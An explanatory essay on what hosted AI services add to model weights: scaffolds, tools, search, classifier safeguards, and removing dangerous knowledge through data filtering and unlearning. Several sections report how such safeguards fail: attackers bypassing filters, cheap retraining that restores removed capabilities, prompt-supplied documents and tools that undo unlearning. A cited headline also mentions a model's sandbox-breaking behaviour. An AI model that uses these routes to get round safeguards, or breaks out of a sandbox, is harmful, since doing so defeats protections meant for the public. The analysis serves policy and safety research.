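# AI capability as a hosted service: what the model weights hold and what deployed access adds

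## What happens when someone uses a hosted AI model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its abilities come mostly from its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs the model on huge amounts of text and practice tasks, adjusting the weights to improve the output. When training ends, the weights are stored in a file, which someone can copy, steal, publish or keep private.

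Most people use AI models as a hosted service. The weights stay on a company's computers, and users send text to the model through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The company adds resources such as web search, a place to run code and hours of computing time, but it also restricts use through filters and rules about who may ask for what. A user may therefore be able to do far more or far less with the service than with the weights alone.

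Some developers publish a model's weights as a file that anyone can download and run. These are called open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access to the model. In November 2025, the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer at a small firm that sells a file-compression program wants a hosted model to look for a security flaw in last week's release and write a short piece of code that triggers it.

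The provider, the company that runs the service and often the model's developer, must first accept the user's account. OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification* says the company may ask for verification before it opens certain models or features. A business may have to send registration documents and a tax number, while an individual may have to send a government ID and perhaps a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation, and a customer who fails keeps their existing access. Passing can give a customer a higher access tier with its own models and safeguards.

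Next, software assembles the prompt, the full text that goes into the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The programmer's request comes last, after a system message that OpenAI's server controls, a list of available tools, instructions from the customer's side, and notes on where the agent is working and which folders it may change. A system message takes priority over a developer's instructions, which take priority over a user's.

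The request next goes through an input filter. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort requests into allowed and blocked. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, lists four areas in which they act: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. It also lists a fifth category for other policy breaches. According to the guide, benign security work can trigger the cyber category, and a request for code that triggers a flaw might plausibly do so. If a classifier blocks the request, the programmer gets a refusal or the request goes to another model. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, blocked cybersecurity requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives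 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The programmer would then get an answer from a model with different weights.

Suppose the filter lets the request through. The service cuts the prompt into tokens, word pieces that each have a number, and runs the weights on them to produce new tokens one after another. Running a trained model in this way is inference, and the computing it uses is inference compute. *Context Scaling* (2026) writes a single run as a probability distribution,

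$$P_\theta(d \mid c),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $c$ for everything in the prompt and $d$ for the output. Nothing in that expression searches the web or opens a file.

The model can't test a compression program by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only outputs a structured request, such as one to compile the program and feed it a damaged archive. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the service runs the model again on the longer text. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. Some tools, such as shell commands or the firm's own database, run on the customer's machines, while others, including web search and a sandbox for code, run on Anthropic's.

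The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and calls it repeatedly (Bolin's term is "harness"). One question can set off hundreds of tool calls, each of which adds text, but every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one run, input and output together. When a Codex conversation gets too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version and continues. The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write on the whole task. Someone has to set this budget because tokens cost money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

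Filters also check the model's replies. Anthropic's classifiers can cut off a reply partway through, in which case programmers should discard the fragment, according to the guide. OpenAI may delay a reply to a user it considers suspect while it runs extra checks, and if the reply fails them, the user sees no text. Otherwise the programmer gets the answer, which in this example is a description of the flaw and a file that triggers it.

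The provider may still review a request after the model has responded. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to look for misuse. OpenAI can temporarily cut off a customer after suspicious cybersecurity activity. If the customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access.

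Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer skips the account check, both filters and the monitoring, unless they install their own. They also have to supply the tools and hardware themselves.

### Three kinds of capability

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system by what training produces and deployment usually leaves fixed. The weights are part of the model, while the system prompt and any database the service searches are part of the system around it. This distinction is sensible, but the question "what can this AI do?" has at least three answers, one each for the model alone, the system with its safeguards on, and the system with them off, because safeguards change how the system behaves.

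Weights-only capability is what a model can do from its weights alone, with no tools and a small running budget. System capability is what the same weights can do with given tools, software and running budget, with safeguards off. Deployed capability is what a particular user can do through the service as offered, with its safeguards on. Safeguards include filters, monitoring, account rules and refusal training, which teaches the model to decline some requests.

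Here is the compression task again, with made-up success rates. One file of weights lies behind every row.

| Situation | Kind of capability | Successes in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Source code pasted into the prompt, one short reply, no tools | Weights-only | 10 |
| Code execution, search and millions of tokens, safeguards off | System | 60 |
| The same service, for a verified security firm | Deployed | 57 |
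| The same service, for an ordinary account, with blocked requests refused | Deployed | 2 |

The security firm gets nearly six times what the bare weights offer, and the ordinary account gets a fifth of what they offer. With the same tools and budget, neither user should exceed the 60, because safeguards can only reduce what a user gets. But the 60 was measured with one particular set of tools, and a customer with a better debugger than the testers had might reach 70. This makes it hard to finish elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test.

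These rates also don't measure uplift, which is how much better someone does with the AI than with whatever they would otherwise have used. An expert who finds the flaw 55 times in 100 by hand gains very little from a service that finds it 57 times.

In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks when the company set the service to block requests rather than pass them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with those safeguards lifted, had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model. Nobody in the blocking test tried to get round the filters, so the result applies to users who simply ask for help. The *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts.

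Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a set of protein-design and bioinformatics programs and had it work without human help. The model matched or beat skilled human operators, and nine of the 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates for drug design. Anthropic published no score for the same work without tools, so the result does not show how much the tools contributed, though the weights alone could not have run a design program.

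### What performance depends on, and who controls it

For a given task, the chance of success is a function of six things:

$$\text{success} = F(W, S, B, A, G, U)$$

Capability, written $F(W,S,B,A,G,U)$, depends on the weights $W$, the software and tools $S$, the running budget $B$, any restricted assets $A$ such as secret data or special equipment, the safeguards $G$, and the user $U$, including their skill. In the formulas below, $0$ means "none", $b$ is a small budget and $t$ is a competent tester. Weights-only capability is $F(W,0,b,0,0,t)$, system capability is $F(W,S,B,A,0,t)$, and deployed capability is $F(W,S,B,A,G,U)$ for one actual user.

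*Context Scaling* has a related formula that uses one symbol for all the policies and interfaces around the model, and separate budgets for training, computation per decision, and gathering context. That suits an engineer deciding where to spend money. For questions of control, it helps to treat tools, safeguards and users separately, because different people control them.

| Factor | Closed model on a hosted service | Open-weight model on one's own machines |
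|---|---|---|
| $W$, weights | Developer | Developer at first, then anyone who retrains the file |
| $S$, software and tools | Provider for tools on its servers, customer for the rest | Whoever runs the model |
| $B$, running budget | Provider sets limits and prices, customer pays | Whoever owns or rents the hardware |
| $A$, restricted assets | Whoever holds them, often a government or company | The same holders |
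| $G$, safeguards | Provider, sometimes under government pressure | Whoever runs the model |
| $U$, user | Provider and government decide who gets in | Anyone with the hardware |

The safeguards row covers two kinds of control. Refusal training is part of the weights, while filters and account rules are separate from them, so a downloaded model comes with only the controls in its weights. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that further training by someone else can remove the controls inside a model, whereas controls on the provider's platform can survive it.

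Governments can act on the last row abruptly. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier in front of it (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In between, Fable 5 had no deployed capability for any customer, though the order did not change its weights. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports similar pressure on OpenAI, which was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

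### The assumption that training fixes capability

Much AI policy focuses almost entirely on $W$. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, attributes this focus to the assumption that the computing and data used in training mainly determine a model's capabilities. If that assumption holds, a developer can test a model once before release to find out what it can do, then put suitable protections in place.

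Goemans and colleagues argue that the assumption is weakening, and they divide the improvements that it misses into three. Inference gain is improvement from spending more computing when the model runs. Systems gain is improvement from better tools and software around the model. Asset gain is improvement from restricted data or equipment that the developer and its testers did not have, such as classified files or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. (They also count narrow fine-tuning, a round of extra training for one purpose, as a systems gain. It fits badly there, since fine-tuning produces new weights.)

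These gains depend on each other, so they can't simply be added together. In the invented task, suppose that tools alone lift the rate from 10 to 35, a bigger budget alone lifts it from 10 to 14, and both together lift it to 60. The bigger budget then adds 4 points without tools and 25 with them. Neither figure is the true inference gain, so anyone quoting one should say what else was in place. The choice of scaffold can also change how much budget a task needs. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports that one open-weight model needed 17,416 tokens for a programming task under one scaffold and 2.4 million under another.

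*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains the appeal of judging a model's capability by its training compute. A model's error in predicting text fell predictably as training compute rose, and regulators can count, detect and withhold training compute because few companies make the chips. This led to training-compute thresholds, which apply legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act sets one at $10^{25}$ operations.

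Ansari goes further than Goemans and colleagues, calling the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Ansari bases this on other people's measurements, and it is too strong if "determines" means "limits". Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that most of the striking systems gains so far came from models at or near the frontier. They also note that extra running time did little for earlier models until reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good results) made it useful. The benefit of tools also depends on training. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools, and Claude calls those more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Training still sets how much a tool or a longer run can add, even where it no longer determines the final score.

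*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a modest repair, which its own text calls imperfect: estimate capability from both kinds of computing, as a weighted sum of logarithms,

$$\text{capability} \approx \alpha \log C_{\text{train}} + \beta \log C_{\text{inference}}.$$

If the two weightings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, ten times more compute at inference would make up for ten times less in training. The same work identifies distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, as another way a small model can become better than its own training compute suggests. But the formula has no term for tools, assets, safeguards or users, so it would give Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same score at equal inference compute. That is correct for system capability, since they are the same model, but it doesn't help predict what an ordinary account can do with either.

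## What a model has memorised and what it can look up

A hosted model's answer to a factual question may come from its weights or from a page the service has just added to the prompt. Users often can't tell which. A developer who wants to keep dangerous facts from users has to deal with both sources, because changing the weights doesn't remove those facts from the pages the service can look up.

### How facts get into the weights

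In training, a model is given the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. If thousands of documents mention that arteries begin at the aorta, these adjustments add up until the model can complete that sentence or answer a question about it. The facts are spread across the weights rather than stored in a list. Each answer depends on many weights that also contribute to many other answers, which is one reason it is hard to remove a single fact.

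Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much the weights can store. They trained models on random data, which has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 2.2 billion weights can hold about one gigabyte. According to *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026), a model of that size in nanochat, a family of small models with public training data, was trained on text from a 171-gigabyte collection of web pages. Its weights therefore can't hold most of that text word for word.

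Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, with the low end coming from a study that used invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to its own models and got about 0.8 bits. These figures are useful mainly for rough sizes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

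Which facts a model memorises depends heavily on how often they are repeated in its training data. Gu and colleagues counted how many documents in nanochat's training collection answer each of several thousand questions. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when over 50 documents contained the answer as when five or fewer did. The smallest model, with 561 million weights, got under 1% of questions exactly right and showed no such pattern.

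Some important kinds of fact rarely appear in text. *LABEL* (2026) tested models on what drugs are for and who must not take them. The open-weight model Granite-3.1-8B got 58.7% right on uses and 12.8% on warnings, which medical texts mention much less often.

Stronger models have gaps too. In *ORQA*, Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) tested 15 models without search on 480 questions drawn from official guidance for 116 occupations. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 62.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% overall, with 100% for financial managers and 0% for actuaries and sheet metal workers, though there were only about four questions per occupation, so a model can easily score zero. The recommended limit on anaesthetic gas in a vet's operating room is 2 parts per million over an hour, but GPT-5.4 chose a different limit when asked.

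Training produces factual knowledge, but also verbatim memorisation and skill. Verbatim memorisation means reproducing a passage word for word, such as a page of the manual for the zip format. Factual knowledge means giving the right answer however someone phrases the question, for instance that zip files usually begin with the letters PK. Skill means doing something with new material, such as finding the flaw in the compression firm's latest release. The random-data experiments measure only rote storage. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, they found that once a model's capacity is full, it begins to pick up general patterns and memorises less of each example.

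### How search fills the gaps

Retrieval is the fetching of outside text for the model to read. For the anaesthetic question, it might go like this:

1. The model outputs a search request with a few words in it, such as "anaesthetic gas exposure limit veterinary".
2. A search engine compares those words with an index, a table of which documents contain which words, and ranks documents higher if they share the rarer ones. Many systems also convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers and look for passages whose numbers are close.
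3. Software fetches the top few pages and cuts out the parts that look relevant.
4. The scaffold adds these parts to the prompt and the cycle continues, as with any other tool.

In the notation $P_\theta(d \mid c)$, retrieval changes the prompt $c$ but not the weights $\theta$, so the next customer's conversation starts without the retrieved page.

Testers measure what a model has memorised separately from what it can look up. A closed-book test gives the model only the question, while an open-book test also gives it a passage containing the answer or a way to find one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test of 2,104 questions. It uses only questions whose answers were confirmed to be in Wikipedia and that were hard for a set of open models. Most models have trained on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer probably means that the fact was in the training data but the model did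 not retain it.

The 2.2-billion-weight nanochat model answered about 25% of a set of real Google questions from memory and about 50% with a relevant passage in the prompt. All the answers were already in its training data, so the passage only repeated them. Two other findings suggest that search is not a substitute for memory. Models given the right passage still did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in training, and irrelevant passages made them do worse.

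*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, the open-weight Qwen-3-4B, on questions about public figures. The model scored 57.7 without tools and 74.6 with them, on a measure of how much of the reference answer the reply contains.

The leading models also gain, but by very different amounts. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* prints scores from the Chinese developer Moonshot on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult specialist questions:

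| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.8 | 67.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.6 | 65.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 57.2 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 51.1 | 70.0 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6 | 58.8 | 16.2 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's own model, ranks fourth without tools and first with them, so a buyer who looked only at the closed-book column would choose the wrong model for a service with search. The gains don't isolate the effect of search, because "tools" may include more than search, and search sometimes finds the test's own answers. The three American models also ran with a fallback, so some of their answers may have come from another model.

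### A small model with a library against a large one without

Suppose a small model has perfect search, while a much larger model has only its weights. With perfect search, if a page anywhere contains what the small model's query describes, that page appears in its prompt.

The small model, which can look things up, does better than the large one on recent, rare or exact facts. It can give the anaesthetic limit, a drug's warnings or the notes for last week's software release, which were written after the large model's training ended. On common facts the two should do equally well, and the large model doesn't have to spend time reading.

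The large model does better when the hard part is knowing what to look for. A doctor who can't identify a patient's disease, for example, can't search for it by name. The small model has to write the query from what its own weights hold, and even a perfect search engine can't make up for a bad query. It also has to understand the page it finds. The 561-million-weight nanochat models got only 2 to 3% of the Google questions right even when the prompt contained the answer, so there is some minimum size below which looking things up is nearly useless.

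Some unwritten know-how can still be learned from text. No single page sets out which kind of bug an experienced programmer would suspect first, but millions of published fixes contain evidence about it. Training can turn that evidence into skill, whereas a search engine has no page to return, so the large model should do much better. Other know-how, such as how a particular cell culture looks shortly before it fails, has never been put into text, so neither model has it. It has to be learned through practice, although reinforcement learning can supply some of that practice for work on a computer.

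Moonshot's table gives a rough real-world version of this comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with tools scored higher than Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra without them, so search made up for a lot of missing knowledge. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where models do scientific work through a command line, DeepSeek scored 15.7 and GPT-6 Astra 68.1, because access to the command line did not make up for DeepSeek's missing skill.

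### Taking dangerous knowledge out

Anyone can train away the refusals of a model whose weights are published, so its developer could instead try to keep it from learning dangerous facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

They used another model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, 8% to 10% of the total. A weaker filter did the same for most of training, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a classifier that let the harmless ones back in. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

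The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and their general abilities did not suffer.

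The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text their filter had removed. The filtered models withstood this attack for up to 10,000 training steps. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Supplying the missing material in the prompt was much more effective. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. They had asked for questions that a layperson could easily answer from the abstract, so the result shows only that a filtered model can answer simple questions about a text it is given, which is much easier than planning an experiment. Circuit breaking, a kind of extra training that disrupts the model's internal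 processing of harmful material, did block these open-book answers. But no defence worked when the model was both trained further and given the abstract.

Later work gave models the means to find the material themselves. Chen and colleagues started with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular facts from a finished model, and then gave the model search and other tools. These are the scores on the questions about public figures, where the developer wants a low number:

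| Qwen-3-4B | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| After unlearning | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| After unlearning and training against looking the facts up | not given | 47.5 |

With tools, the model that had "forgotten" these people scored higher than the original did from memory. On a test about copyrighted books, unlearning cut the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools brought it back to 29.8. The last row of the table is more encouraging, but the extra training teaches a kind of refusal. The model still has search and learns not to use it for certain questions. Someone with the weights could presumably train this refusal away too.

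Web search does not always restore facts that a model has unlearned. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), a memory that lasts between sessions brought back forgotten facts, but web search lowered scores in all six combinations of model and method, both for the facts the model was supposed to forget and for those it was supposed to keep. Poor search results can evidently make a model's answers worse. A survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), warns that even within the model itself, suppressing an answer more strongly does not necessarily remove the knowledge more thoroughly.

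### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest public trial so far of removing material from training data concerns hacking. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October 2026 and published the weights in early November. During development, the company noticed material on cyberattacks in the texts for the middle phase of training and in the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot removed this material from both and kept the general programming material.

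Moonshot compared the result with a similar version it had trained without these measures. On xdev-bench-hard, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and the released one 81%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released version still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

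The measures lowered the score by 9.5 points, leaving the model with about nine-tenths of the unrestricted version's score on this test. One fairly obvious explanation is that finding and exploiting flaws draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, as IT之家 reports, so the new model started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

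The Indian Express quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro probably meets that modest goal. It scored 81% on the test on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7%, and GPT-6 Astra did about twice as well as K3.1 Pro on another hacking test, ExploitGym. But the 81% was measured on the weights as Moonshot published them, before anyone trains the missing material back in.

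### Does the danger go with the knowledge?

Stephen Casper, one of the leaders of the *Deep Ignorance* study, put the case for removal strongly in a press release from the University of Oxford (2025). He said that a filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The danger comes from particular knowledge.
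2. A developer can find that knowledge in the training data and remove it without spoiling the model.
3. A model that never saw the knowledge can't work it out from everything else.
4. Users can't put it back.

If all four hold, the model is safe to publish, at least as far as that danger goes.

The first premise is plausible for some of biology, where a few precise facts may matter a great deal. It looks wrong for hacking, given the Kimi result. O'Brien and colleagues themselves suspect that filtering works for precise facts from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abuse, which require no special knowledge.

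The second has held up fairly well. The main worry is that filtering is imprecise. Most of the documents that a keyword filter drops are probably harmless, and documents that look harmless can contain dangerous details. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens instead of whole documents.

Evidence on the third comes from models that work with proteins instead of words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data and built models of increasing size. One task was to predict the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size about 36% as much as unfiltered models did, compared with 99% on other proteins. Filtering therefore greatly weakened the models on viral proteins,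 especially the larger models, but they still learned something about viruses from non-viral proteins.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest model with about $80 of computing. They estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. An attacker who only wants the model to use a particular document can paste it into the prompt for free.

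Defenders of removal can argue that it makes misuse more expensive, even if it doesn't eliminate the danger. O'Brien and colleagues point to the cost of the text rather than the computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Developers can also raise the computing cost. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on filtered data, repeatedly interrupting the training to push its weights away from predicting medical text. Restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, which nobody has shown, an attack that costs $100 would cost $2,000. That would stop some people, but hardly a well-funded group. One attacker can also publish the retrained weights, so that everyone else only has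 to download them.

O'Brien and colleagues have a better answer on search. They argue that if a model can find the dangerous page, so can a person with a search engine, so the model adds little uplift. This is convincing for a single fact on a single page, but less so when the model picks the relevant parts out of hundreds of papers and explains them to a beginner.

Removing risky knowledge makes more sense for a hosted model, since the provider can refuse to let customers retrain the weights and can control what the search tool returns. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the risky knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. Other researchers want to separate the knowledge inside the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines it to particular weights that the developer can delete, but reports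 tests only on very small models and predicts that material in the prompt would get round the method. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also aims to control who can use a risky capability. A provider could then give a vaccine researcher the full version and ordinary accounts the reduced one.

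## What tools and surrounding software add

Search gives a model facts it lacks. Other parts of a scaffold let a model test its work, track what it has tried, or pass part of a job to another model. Researchers disagree about how much these tools add, partly because they measure the gains from very different starting points.

### How the loop works

A scaffold is built around the loop from the compression example, in which the model requests a tool call and receives the result. Many scaffolds also prompt the model to write a plan first, such as to list the functions that read file headers and test each one. If a damaged archive doesn't crash the program, the model tries something else. When the prompt gets too long, the scaffold shortens or drops the older parts. The run ends when the model reports that the job is done or reaches a limit.

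*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, describes several versions of this loop. In ReAct, the simplest, the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals, then carries out the highest-rated one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs a simple loop but can start extra copies of the model to search through code or plan.

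Some of the most useful parts of a scaffold are mundane. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran four small open-weight models under five scaffolds, on 18 tasks that each required the model to produce files. Of 357 usable runs, 127 ended with none of the required files, though 85 of those had finished normally. One of the scaffolds was Wang and Huang's own, built around checks that a run must pass before it can finish. It had the highest average score with every model, but switching off the checks made no clear difference. A rule that stops the model from repeating the same tool call mattered much more for the smallest model. Without that rule, its score fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and eight of the 18 tasks ended with no file.

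### Three kinds of tool

A code sandbox is an isolated computer on which the model can run programs. The model can write a program to do a long calculation instead of predicting the result token by token. If the program is wrong, an error message often shows where.

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests general reasoning, describes an example in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. With a sandbox, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program that found routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. Smaller models can benefit too. In a mid-competition contest, ARC Prize (2026) gave first place to a small open model that plays the games by writing and running Python.

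A specialised scientific model has learned something the language model hasn't, such as how a protein folds. The language model chooses the inputs, runs the specialised model and decides what to do with the output, as Mythos 5 did with its protein-design programs. This works well only if the language model can recognise a bad output. Robotics has divided work this way for years. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Google researchers showed in 2022 that a language model could break a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, like fetching a rag. A robotics model then had to carry out the movements.

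Another copy of the same model adds no knowledge, because it has the same weights. But it starts with a fresh prompt, without the first copy's mistakes, and several copies can work at once. Whether this helps seems to depend on the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a scaffold in which one copy plans, another acts and a third rates the progress. On the harder questions, Anthropic's models did better with it than with ReAct, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not.

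### Compute-equivalent gain

A calculator might add 10 points on an arithmetic test and a search tool 10 points on a history test, but those gains are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the tool or technique.

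To calculate it, take a model trained with an amount of compute $C$ and measure its performance with the improvement added. Then estimate $C'$, the training compute that a plain model would need to perform equally well. The gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from tools for Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that other researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much compute to train. A model without tools would therefore need more than 20 times Toolformer's training compute to match it on these tests, which is a gain of more than 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with seven times its compute, which shows only that the gain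 was more than 7.

The definition assumes that developers used the training compute as efficiently as possible. By later standards, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on too little text for its size, so a better-trained plain model could probably have matched it with less compute, which would make the true gain smaller.

The 2023 survey covered tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most techniques improved results on some benchmark by as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training compute would, and several matched a more than 20-fold increase. Extra training typically cost under 1% of the original training, but some techniques made the model far more expensive to run. An agent called LATS achieved the equivalent of a more than 10-fold increase on a programming test, at about 80 times the running cost, so part of the gain attributed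 to its scaffold came from using more compute at inference.

Davidson and colleagues took all their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as useful as 20 times more training would, because extra training improves a model at almost everything, whereas a calculator mostly improves its arithmetic. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models from before developers routinely trained with tools. It would be hard to find a plain version of a 2026 model to compare against.

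### The same weights in different scaffolds

Recent studies mostly run one model under several scaffolds and omit the conversion into training compute. *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, uses public results for 18 models on eight benchmarks, including software repair, web browsing and scientific programming. Each benchmark typically had a general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python, and one designed for that benchmark.

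In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare that to two years of progress in running models, which typically cuts prices tenfold a year. Most of the specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so by using far more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and reading files, it helped some models and hurt others. As a result, any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order when the scaffold changed.

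In the same study, scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after allowing for price and benchmark. That result depends on which models and scaffolds were in the data. All 18 models came from four leading developers, and adding a few very weak ones would have made the choice of model look more important. The specialised scaffolds may also be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to work as well elsewhere.

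*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites public results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small set of real software bugs with a scaffold made for programming, but 34% with a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% with the same change. A buyer who compared Sonnet's 34% with GPT-5's 46% would pick the weaker model for that job, since Sonnet scored higher than GPT-5 when both used the same scaffold.

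Starace ran a more controlled comparison, with three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, and published predictions in advance. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and the gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures. The baseline scaffold also had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organised the work.

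Small tests can make a scaffold's effect look more certain than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a difference of 0.267 between GPT-4o's scores on customer-service tasks under different scaffolds. With 15 tasks per scaffold, that is a difference of four tasks, while random variation between runs was about two tasks.

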